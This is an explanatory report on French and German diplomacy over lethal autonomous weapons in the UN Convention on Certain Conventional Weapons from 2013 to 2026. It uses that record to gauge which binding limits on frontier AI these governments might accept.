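# French and European diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons, and what it predicts about accepting limits on frontier AI

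## Which weapons, which treaty and which AI limits are being compared?

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). France and Germany chaired the first three years of the talks, and in 2017 they proposed a non-binding declaration while other states were calling for a ban. The talks have still not produced a treaty. Russia blocked the start of formal negotiations in November 2026, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028.

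Governments face a similar choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can ask developers for promises or bind them by law, and the law can be mild or severe. A government's conduct on autonomous weapons can help predict which limits it will accept on frontier AI only if the weapons and limits being compared are similar. An "autonomous weapon" may be a landmine or a drone that selects its own targets, and a "limit on AI" may be a requirement to file a form or an order to stop.

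### The weapons

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes how Ukrainian experts believe the drones worked. An operator programmed each drone to fly towards a chosen place, such as the petrol station, and stored images of the terrain could keep it on course. As it approached, an onboard Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars selected a target it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none in the group of about six was transmitting radio signals.

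*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from one side in the war, since Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage. The Times's reporters photographed the computers inside two drones, but their article does not show the drone that killed the three people.

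With most AI-guided drones in that war, however, an operator chooses the target and machine vision then keeps the drone locked onto it during the final approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, does not count such lock-on as autonomy in the relevant sense. Under the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the attack by matching a "target profile", such as the shape, speed or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person knows what kind of target the weapon will strike, but not necessarily which one.

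That definition doesn't require AI. Mines fit it, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The common remark that autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" is therefore ambiguous. A former UN disarmament chief recalled in an article for the Carnegie Council that delegates at the 2016 talks generally agreed with it. They clearly meant something more capable than a landmine.

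States have worked on their own definition in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party to the convention. The group discusses the subject and makes recommendations but has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. From 2024 it used a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round. The definition in the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand.

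According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair drew a finer distinction when explaining later wording. Attackers may pick out a specific group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation, or they may give the machine a category and let it work out which objects to hit. A weapon used in the second way is still a LAWS. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a borderline case. Russia could argue that its operator chose the petrol station and the machine only chose where to strike it, but a critic would answer that "propane tanks" is a category and that the machine chose the target.

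### What "human control" means

Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported that the main point of common ground at the first meeting, in May 2014, was the need for "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions. The agreement was weaker than it looked, since by 2016 the United States said it preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Read strictly, control suggests that somebody can still steer or stop the weapon, while a careful decision to launch it might satisfy a requirement of judgement.

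The rolling text joined the two into "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed what states should do to ensure it. They should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters. They should also be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. Human control in this debate mostly means limits that people set beforehand, plus some ability to intervene afterwards. The listed measures do not require a person to approve each shot. According to the ICRC, this is close to present practice, since almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, and armed forces generally aim them only at military objects such as missiles, radars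 or warships.

The phrase rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage, and to take precautions. The CCW's parties accept that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia said that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control for itself and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria wanted negotiations on a treaty text and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the group's draft at the last minute.

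### The treaty

The CCW's main text contains general provisions, such as how states join and how they can add new rules. The actual prohibitions and restrictions sit in annexed protocols, five so far, as UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains. A state must accept at least two protocols to join but may decline the others, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. Membership therefore varies from one protocol to the next, as the March 2025 totals in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* show:

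| Part of the treaty | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | General provisions | 128 |
| Protocol I | Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| Protocol II | Mines and booby-traps | 96 |
| Amended Protocol II | Stricter rules on the same weapons | 107 |
| Protocol III | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| Protocol IV | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| Protocol V | Explosive remnants of war | 99 |

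The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine are all parties to the framework convention. Iran and North Korea are not.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blamed this rule for the lack of progress on autonomous weapons at that year's review conference, which the parties hold every five years. A government can also block procedural decisions. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation, and the parties ended up meeting informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) reports.

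Consensus is more a habit than a written rule. A United Nations record of the Third Review Conference notes that the parties had always worked by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. But the rules of procedure do not specify a way of voting. They refer back to the convention, which requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original treaty. Delegates adopted that treaty in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, cites a 1995 opinion of the UN's legal office that this episode created no rule for the future and that the conference is free to choose another procedure. The brief concludes that a majority could change the practice. However, states that value their veto might not take part in such a vote.

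### How autonomous weapons entered the CCW

The subject came to the UN as a human rights issue in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, raised it in a report. Sixteen countries then backed discussing it under the CCW. The former disarmament chief who wrote for the Carnegie Council had wanted the issue moved out of the human rights committee. She gives two reasons why states settled on the CCW: it could take an additional protocol, and it worked by consensus, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. The consensus rule meant that sceptical governments could always block the talks.

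On 11 November 2013, France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, put forward a draft mandate for a three-day informal meeting of experts, and the parties adopted it four days later with a fourth day added, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). The mandate was modest, covering only discussion of "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* shows that Simon-Michel chaired the 2014 meeting and Germany's Michael Biontino chaired the 2015 and 2016 meetings.

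At those meetings, states were mostly still working out what they thought. Few had a national policy in 2014. In 2015 France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, while Israel and the United States kept the option open. By 2016, fourteen states were calling for a pre-emptive ban. Biontino consulted widely, circulated discussion papers and asked governments for written contributions; France was one of five that sent one. His 2015 report, issued in his personal capacity, set out the disagreements in detail. Such work by a chair is good evidence that the chair's government takes the subject seriously, but weak evidence of what rules it would accept, because a chair has to serve delegations that want opposite things.

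In December 2016 the parties created the formal GGE, with a mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". It first met in November 2017 under an Indian chair, after the non-aligned states had argued that two Western European chairs in a row were enough. North Macedonia, Belgium, Brazil and the Netherlands have chaired it since. The UN timeline lists neither France nor Germany as a chair, but France presided over the unsuccessful review conference of December 2021, according to UNODA.

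### Promises, protocols and separate treaties

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists several outcomes that delegations had proposed by 2018: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures.

A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal obligation. A government that signs one and later ignores it may face embarrassment but breaks no treaty. A declaration can still be detailed, and it can shape military manuals or purchasing rules if governments choose to follow it.

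A new CCW protocol would bind the states that join it under international law. They would have to bring their armed forces into line with it, and other parties could hold them in breach if they failed. The CCW's parties must first adopt the text by consensus, and each state must then decide whether to be bound, so a government can vote for a protocol, or choose not to block it, and still stay out. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, asked in October 2026 for negotiations on what would be the sixth protocol.

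Willing states can also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Those negotiators aimed for consensus but could fall back on a majority vote, so no single objector could block them. Such a treaty binds its members as firmly as a CCW protocol would, but places no new duties on states that don't join. Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners began to favour this route for autonomous weapons after the 2021 failure. A separate treaty avoids the veto that the CCW gives the main military powers, but those powers may not join it.

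Diplomats use the word "instrument" for all of these outcomes. Since 2023 the GGE's mandate has been to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, so a government can support an instrument and still want only a declaration.

A proposal's legal form is also separate from its content. Many proposals follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit one class of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A declaration could use this approach as easily as a treaty could.

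### The limits on frontier AI

A binding limit on frontier AI is a legal duty that restricts how developers build, train, release or use the most capable models. It may sit in a national statute, in European Union law or in a treaty. The possible duties run roughly from light to heavy:

1. Reporting and transparency. Developers must tell a regulator or the public what they have built, how they tested it and what has gone wrong. They may still build and sell whatever they like.
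2. Mandatory evaluation and risk management. Developers must test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and reduce the risks they find. The duty costs money and can delay a release.
3. Prohibited uses or capabilities. The law rules out particular applications, or models that can do particular things, whatever precautions the developer takes.
4. Licensing, or caps on training compute. A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold, or may not exceed a set amount of computation. Training compute, the total number of calculations that go into making a model, is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts.
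5. A halt. Developers must stop training more capable models, for a fixed period or until some condition holds.

The order is only approximate, because the details of a rule can matter more than its category. A ban on a use that no company wants changes nobody's behaviour, and neither does a compute cap set far above any planned model. A reporting duty that exposed trade secrets might meet stronger resistance than either. Later sections use this scale to place the rules that European governments have written, accepted or refused, based on how much each one demanded.

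The weapons proposals also fit on it, loosely. The legal reviews, realistic testing and internal investigation of incidents in the GGE's rolling text resemble the second kind of limit, and its prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with IHL resembles the third. The nearest equivalent to a halt was a call during the GGE's 2020 session for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons while states negotiated.

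## What did France and Germany propose in 2017, and why not a ban?

France and Germany brought their proposal to the first meeting of the GGE in November 2017. Their working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, is the fourth of ten in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The two governments proposed measures that would have created no legal duty. They wanted the CCW's parties to adopt a political declaration, which a code of conduct might accompany or follow. They also favoured more openness about how states vet new weapons, and a committee of technical experts.

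### What the proposal contained

The main element of the French and German proposal was a declaration. According to Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, the two delegations told the meeting that a prohibition was premature and that they preferred a declaration and other "soft law" measures. Acheson was reporting for Reaching Critical Will, which supports a ban, but the account of the proposal reports its supporters' arguments fairly. Switzerland, one of those supporters, said a declaration could describe the characteristics of autonomous weapons, commit governments to a certain level of human control and spell out the relevant legal requirements.

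In their own remarks that day, France said that humans must keep the ability to make the final decision on lethal force, and Germany said that life-and-death decisions need human control. By Acheson's count, every state in the room already accepted some degree of human control, so a declaration saying this would mostly have put existing opinion in writing. It could still have been useful, because delegations disagreed about how much control they meant.

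Accounts of the code of conduct differ. Acheson lists a "politically binding" code, meaning one without legal force, as one possible measure among several. Wareham (2018) says France and Germany asked the CCW to produce both the declaration and the code in 2018. That account comes from *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of organisations seeking a ban. The difference matters a little because a code normally sets out how ministries and armed forces should behave, while a declaration can be limited to what governments believe. A firm date for the code would therefore have made the package more demanding.

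The transparency measures concerned legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Each state runs its own reviews and decides how much to tell others about them. France and Germany, along with Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland, supported relying on these reviews and making them more transparent. Brazil agreed that states could standardise their reviews but said this did not remove the need for a multilateral instrument. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, asked how a review could establish that a weapon was lawful if the weapon kept learning after the review ended.

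The committee of technical experts would have sat within the CCW. Cuba and Brazil disliked the idea because the committee's membership would be limited, whereas every party can attend the GGE. France and Germany proposed it again in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), crediting their 2017 paper, and France was still suggesting a consultative committee of this kind in 2024.

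The package would sit at the reporting and transparency end of the scale of AI limits set out earlier, and would be only voluntary.

### The alternatives

Campaigners and a growing number of states wanted a ban. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined them during the November 2017 meetings, bringing the number of states to 22. Wareham's report lists no European Union members among them, and the only European name is the Holy See. Many more states supported new law of some kind. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, urged the CCW to start negotiating. The campaign wanted states to finish negotiating a protocol before 2020 that would outlaw developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. It pointed to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone used such lasers widely.

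Austria became the first EU member to call for a ban, in April 2018. That August it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a legally binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control (PAX, *Crunch Time*, 2019). PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that supports a ban, counted this paper and the Franco-German one as the two concrete proposals then before the group.

The Austrian-Brazilian-Chilean proposal is harder to dismiss as premature than a ban. A treaty can guarantee human control by regulating how states use their weapons, without outlawing a whole class of them, and negotiators could have defined that class later. France and Germany could have supported negotiations on such a treaty while still considering a ban premature. They stayed with a declaration, which suggests that they objected to a binding treaty as well as to a ban.

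A third group of governments wanted neither a treaty nor a declaration. The GGE recorded the view, quoted by PAX, that IHL already applied in full and no further legal measures were needed. In November 2017 the United States said it did not then support a politically or legally binding agreement. Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that national weapon reviews were the best way to deal with the problem. Israel and the United States added that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian harm. Russia wanted to proceed by "little steps".

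France and Germany therefore held a middle position. The EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland backed their proposal, Japan called it "persuasive and valuable", and Italy thought it merited consideration. Brazil wanted a treaty but did not entirely reject a declaration, if it helped states agree on a definition and on how IHL applies. Algeria wanted to reverse the order, with a binding protocol first and voluntary measures afterwards. Zambia had reservations about the proposal's substance.

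### The reasons the governments gave

In Acheson's and Wareham's accounts of the 2017 meeting, France and Germany opposed a ban essentially because they considered it "premature". France maintained that LAWS belonged entirely to the future, and it defined them narrowly as weapons that operate without any human supervision. It also said that it could not consider deploying such systems unless somebody had proved that they could comply with IHL. If the weapons do not exist and existing law would forbid using them, a treaty is not urgent. Supporters of a ban agreed that the weapons did not yet exist but thought this made a treaty more urgent, because a ban is easiest to agree before armies have bought the weapons and planned around them.

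Unclear definitions are often cited as a reason for going slowly, but in 2017 the United Kingdom and Israel made this argument much more than Germany did. The United Kingdom said it was too early to ban weapons that states had not defined, and Israel said it was too early to define them. Acheson called the combination a catch-22. Germany and other delegations said states could not wait to resolve every complexity before acting. Egypt observed that states had banned blinding lasers without first agreeing on a definition.

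The European Union raised the worry about civilian research, telling the August 2018 meeting that the group's work "should not hamper progress in civilian research and development", according to *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a 2018 article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Algeria had already answered this argument in 2017, saying that the ban on blinding lasers had not harmed the civilian laser industry. The experts on the 2017 technology panel generally agreed that a ban would not interfere with other uses of the technology. One of them, Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind, said his company supported a ban.

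The comparison with lasers is limited because a laser built to blind people is a recognisable device, while software that picks out vehicles in a video feed has many peaceful uses. Sweden warned the same meeting that this made a technical definition difficult. But the campaigners wanted to prohibit using the software to select and attack targets without human control. Such a ban would not affect research unless verification required inspectors to look at civilian code.

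The remaining reason was to keep the main military powers involved. The two governments came close to saying so in their 2021 paper, which called the CCW the appropriate forum "notably because of its multilateral nature". The European Union had likewise told the 2017 meeting that the CCW was the relevant forum because it combined many parties' diplomatic, legal and military expertise. Rubner (2020) made the full case on Germany's behalf in *Diplomats vs. Robots*. Rubner argued that states sign non-binding texts more readily because they can leave them if circumstances change. Such a text can later become the basis of a treaty, or contribute to customary law, which binds states through their general practice. A treaty without the states that have the technology would, in Rubner's view, impose no more on those states than any other moral appeal. Rubner's example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions,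 had 110 parties by 2020 but none of the main producers and users.

If a soft instrument was meant to bring in the United States and Russia, it failed at first. Wareham reports that both countries, together with Israel and the United Kingdom, strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures. France and Germany had given up on a legally binding instrument and gained nothing in return. The soft approach did better over the next two years, when the CCW's parties agreed on a set of non-binding principles, which either Washington or Moscow could have blocked. It did eventually secure their participation, but the text was much thinner than the one campaigners wanted.

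### The motives that analysts inferred

The ECFR article finds several competing pressures behind Germany's official reasons. The German public was uneasy about military matters, and many decision-makers still thought of their country as a "civilian power" that solves conflicts through diplomacy. In March 2018 the new coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to reject autonomous weapons outside human control. In ECFR's translation, the parties wanted such weapons "proscribed around the world", while in Rubner's they wanted to "condemn them worldwide". The German verb, *ächten*, allows both readings. This ambiguity was useful because a treaty would satisfy the first reading, but a declaration might be enough for the second.

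At the same time, the German government was preparing an AI strategy, due in December 2018, to put Germany at the forefront of AI research. ECFR suggests that the government may have been wary of limiting its options too early. It also wanted a common position with France, especially after Donald Trump's election, and France would not support a full ban. In March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticised Germany for going along with France's reluctance. ECFR concluded that the joint proposal was an attempt to please everyone.

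The coalition pledge came four months after the 2017 paper, so it cannot explain why Germany chose a declaration, but it helps explain why Germany later had to present the declaration as a step towards something stronger. The wish to stay close to France fits the dates better, and so does a general concern for civilian AI, which the EU was already raising in 2017.

The pledge was also narrower than it sounded. In 2018, the German government told members of parliament that its answers to their questions covered only conceivable future weapons entirely removed from human decisions over life and death. A government can promise to outlaw such weapons without giving up anything it plans to buy.

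Germany's motive matters for predicting its position on frontier AI. If Germany was protecting its AI research, it should be at least as reluctant to accept limits on the models themselves, because those limits would target its civilian industry directly. If it was mostly aligning itself with France, its position on AI treaties should depend heavily on what France wants. The evidence from 2017 and 2018 does not separate the two motives, because France's preferences and German industry's interests favored the same policy.

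### A first step or the last one?

Frank Sauer, a German specialist on autonomous weapons who went with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to the August 2018 talks, told ECFR he thought the declaration was a good first step. But he worried that some countries would support it "with the aim of making it the last step of the talks", which would leave Germany short of the ban its coalition agreement had promised.

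Others disliked even the first step. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) told the CCW's annual meeting that declarations and codes of conduct fell far short of what was needed, and that some of the proposals assumed somebody would develop the weapons. The Nobel Women's Initiative feared that a code would legitimise research towards the weapons. But according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017), some supporters of a ban could accept a declaration as an interim measure if it pointed clearly towards binding rules in the near term.

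In Germany, the Greens and the Left Party took the harder line and wanted a treaty among willing states, outside the CCW if necessary. The Bundestag rejected three of their motions in 2020. Rubner reports that they argued that a binding treaty influences even states that stay out, and that working towards soft law means giving up on a binding norm too soon.

The German Federal Foreign Office in effect replied to Sauer in a November 2019 press release, *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles*. It said the government still aimed for "a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" and described non-binding principles as a foundation for regulation. Heiko Maas, the foreign minister, stressed that Germany had by no means reached its objective.

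This reply answers the charge that Germany wanted to stop at a declaration, but it does not address Sauer's concern about the other countries that might sign. The reply also came only from Germany, and France had made no comparable promise of a ban. The next stage the ministry described was a "normative framework" made up of a final list of principles and some operational guidelines, and nothing in that description required a treaty.

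### The eleven guiding principles

The CCW never adopted the Franco-German declaration itself. In 2018 the GGE drew up a list of "possible guiding principles", and in 2019 it affirmed an expanded list of eleven. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should operate them within a responsible chain of human command. Other principles cover weapon reviews, testing, and safeguards against hacking and theft. One is that policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and another endorses the CCW as a suitable forum. Both reflect positions that France, Germany and the EU had defended since 2017.

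On 26 September 2019 France and Germany took the list to a meeting in New York of the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of states they had launched that year. More than 50 foreign ministers attended, according to the German foreign ministry, and ministers endorsed a joint declaration with the principles attached. The text, *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, encourages states to apply the principles worldwide and to expand on them. It also calls for an "effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework". That phrase leaves the legal form open, so the declaration did not meet the condition some supporters of a ban had set for accepting one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2019), published in response, urged France, Germany and the others to begin negotiating a treaty instead.

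The CCW's parties adopted the eleven principles at their annual meeting that November. Maas said they had reached consensus on "red lines" for the first time, and his ministry called the principles the first politically binding rules on the subject. The term "red lines" is an overstatement, because none of the eleven identifies a weapon that states may not build or use.

Article 36 (2019), a British group named after the provision on weapon reviews, objected to how France and Germany had presented the 2019 list. That list added one paragraph to the GGE's 2018 list. The two governments then framed this agreed text as "a political declaration", which they had been proposing since 2017.

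The German foreign ministry, by contrast, says that many proposals from a 2018 Franco-German draft declaration were included in the principles, and that Germany therefore achieved many of its key demands. Both accounts can be true. France and Germany may well have shaped the principles in Geneva and then presented them in New York as a declaration. Article 36 is still right about the New York event, where ministers endorsed principles that the GGE had already affirmed and committed to little that was new.

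## How far have France and Germany moved since then?

By late 2026 France and Germany had stopped calling a prohibition premature. They supported banning some autonomous weapons and, along with about forty other governments, had said they were ready to negotiate. But their joint statements and working papers did not commit them to a treaty, and they still wanted any agreement to come from the CCW, where Russia or the United States could block it.

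### Prohibitions enter the position

In September 2021, shortly before the review conference that France would chair, France and Germany submitted an outline of what the CCW's parties might agree on. It combined a "normative framework" of principles with an "operational framework" of measures that governments would carry out at home, such as training operators and investigating violations.

In 2017, France and Germany wanted a declaration about human control in general. The biggest change by 2021 was their proposal that states commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. Other lethal weapons with autonomous functions would stay lawful under certain conditions, including limits on where and for how long armed forces could use them.

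The outline left its legal form open, since "commitment" and "agreement" would suit a treaty or a declaration equally well. The operational half was to be a "compilation of measures and policies", which sounds more like shared guidelines than a protocol. The German foreign ministry had also used "normative framework" in 2019 for a list of principles with some guidelines attached.

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) turned this division into an explicit two-tier approach. They offered it as a contribution to that year's GGE report, aiming for recommendations everyone could accept. By early 2023, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, many countries agreed on the approach, including some that were developing the technology. They still disagreed about whether it needed a binding treaty or only national standards.

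A government could say it supports prohibiting a weapon and mean only that states should promise not to use it, or that existing humanitarian law already forbids it.

The GGE's 2023 mandate (reprinted in CCW, 2025) likewise committed nobody to a treaty. The group was to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It was to meet for ten days a year and finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it took until September 2026.

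Germany went a little further on its own. In a November 2024 working paper, it promised to keep working towards an "effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons within the CCW, and towards regulation of other weapons with autonomous functions (Germany, 2024). "Effective" might mean that the ban should have legal force, or that the states with the technology should take part in it. The rest of the paper suggests the second meaning. In it, Germany describes a search for a "landing zone" that every party could accept, calls the GGE the key international forum, and welcomes a UN General Assembly resolution for stressing the group's central role. It does not ask for a treaty or negotiations.

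### Ready to negotiate

France and Germany both signed the request for negotiations that Brazil's delegate read out on 5 September 2025 on behalf of 39 CCW parties and three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) describes the rolling text as good enough to fulfil the GGE's mandate and to serve as a basis for negotiating an instrument. The signatories were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", and they thought negotiators could settle whatever the GGE had not resolved by the end of its mandate.

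This was a real change of position from 2017, when the Non-Aligned Movement urged the CCW to start negotiating and France and Germany offered a declaration instead.

However, the statement did not call for a treaty. It referred to "an instrument" without specifying its legal form. The signatories also cited the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC on the need for urgent action, but did not repeat their request for a legal instrument by 2026.

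France's and Germany's national statements are better evidence of their preferences than this omission, because the text's wording shows the most that all 42 governments could agree on. Several signatories, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, openly wanted a binding protocol but signed the vaguer text anyway.

Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called signing "a very low level of ask" and criticised the British government for refusing even that. Like France and Germany, Britain had resisted a ban in 2017 and insisted on the CCW as the forum. Its absence suggests that signing was a small but not automatic step for a major European military power allied to the United States.

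In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement almost word for word as a working paper on behalf of 44 states, still including France and Germany. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. The paper added nothing to the French and German position, but it put that position into the official documents of the CCW's annual meeting.

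France and Germany were more active on content. Also in 2025, they and nine other European states submitted a joint paper on the "human element" in the use of these weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The eleven included all seven sponsors of the 2022 paper.

### The expert report of September 2026

The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Brazil read an updated statement, now on behalf of 47 countries, which again called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations "within the CCW on an instrument". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had supported negotiating on this basis, 70 of them parties to the CCW. France and Germany are among the 76 because of what they signed in 2025, and they probably signed the updated statement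 too. The same monitoring group counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, so supporting a treaty and being ready to negotiate on this draft were still separate positions.

The 47 countries endorsed the draft as it stood at the start of the week. The GGE adopted a weaker version early on Saturday morning.

Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a few days later at a meeting for which the United Nations published an automatic transcript. The report contains an agreed description of LAWS and confirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risks and to keep people accountable. Delegates at the same meeting also described what had gone missing:

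- Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of language on making the weapons reliable and predictable and their use traceable.
- Ireland missed the legal review of weapons after somebody modifies them, and any mention of ethics.
- Norway missed a requirement that a human authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
- Brazil said that the wording on prohibitions had become weaker, and that the report no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

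Løvold reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed for the deletions. The ICRC, which had urged the group in August to adopt the complete draft, called the report a missed opportunity but still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Some of the deleted provisions resembled France and Germany's own earlier proposals. In their 2021 outline, the two governments had asked for testing to establish that a weapon was reliable and predictable, and for human approval of any substantial change to a mission's parameters. Neither put much emphasis on the deletions. France said the report was never meant to be exhaustive, and listed legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission as subjects for further work by experts. Germany said it would have liked more but called the report "an excellent result", given how easily somebody could have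 derailed the talks.

Both governments evidently cared more about reaching an agreement that included everyone than about keeping their own provisions in it. That fits the 2017 case for a soft instrument, which was attractive partly because it would keep the main military powers involved.

### What the two governments asked for next

The GGE recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what should follow. A preparatory committee began meeting on 7 September, and France and Germany each spoke about the next mandate on two successive days.

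France told the opening session that it hoped for "a new mandate to discuss a future instrument", according to the United Nations transcript. The next day it said that this "could be a mandate for negotiations". It then acknowledged that views differed and offered to work on any mandate that could win consensus. The transcripts are machine-generated, probably from an interpreter's English, so the difference between "discuss" and "negotiate" may mean little, but France's offer to accept a weaker mandate if others objected is clearer.

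Germany did not mention negotiations on either day. It looked forward to "discussing the next mandate" and to further work on "a meaningful instrument", and it repeated that the CCW was the right forum. The omission was hardly a retreat, since Germany had already signed two statements declaring itself ready to negotiate. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, however, told the same meeting that it was time to move to negotiations, and Austria and Ireland warned that another round of discussion would not be enough.

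France and Germany had also circulated a paper with Belgium and Singapore that set out options for the next stage. These ranged from continuing the existing discussions, which Brazil rejected, to using Article 8 of the convention, which Panama noted with approval. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) was also promoting Article 8, because it lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy of the 128 parties had already supported negotiations, so in principle the majority existed. By listing Article 8, France and Germany acknowledged a way around the usual deadlock, but the list does not show which option its sponsors prefer.

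The two governments' reasons that week were mostly about procedure. France said views differed and experts had unfinished work. Germany said consensus requires concessions from all sides. Neither told the meeting why it left the legal form open. Singapore did explain its hesitation. It called a legally binding instrument the "gold standard" but argued that a premature one that lacked the states with significant capabilities would hardly be effective. Rubner made nearly the same case for Germany's policy in 2020. It is reasonable to suspect that Paris and Berlin still agree with it, although they did not say so in September.

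### From Peru's draft to "elaborate"

In October, seven states asked for negotiations on a protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a finished draft by that year's annual meeting. France and Germany were not among the sponsors, although Belgium had just written the options paper with them.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the conference's committee on the subject, allowed more time in the draft mandate he released on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Protocols are binding, so Schialer was proposing to settle whether the agreement would be binding, which the GGE's mandate had left open.

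On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Using the vaguer word "instrument" probably helped the resolution's supporters win so many votes.

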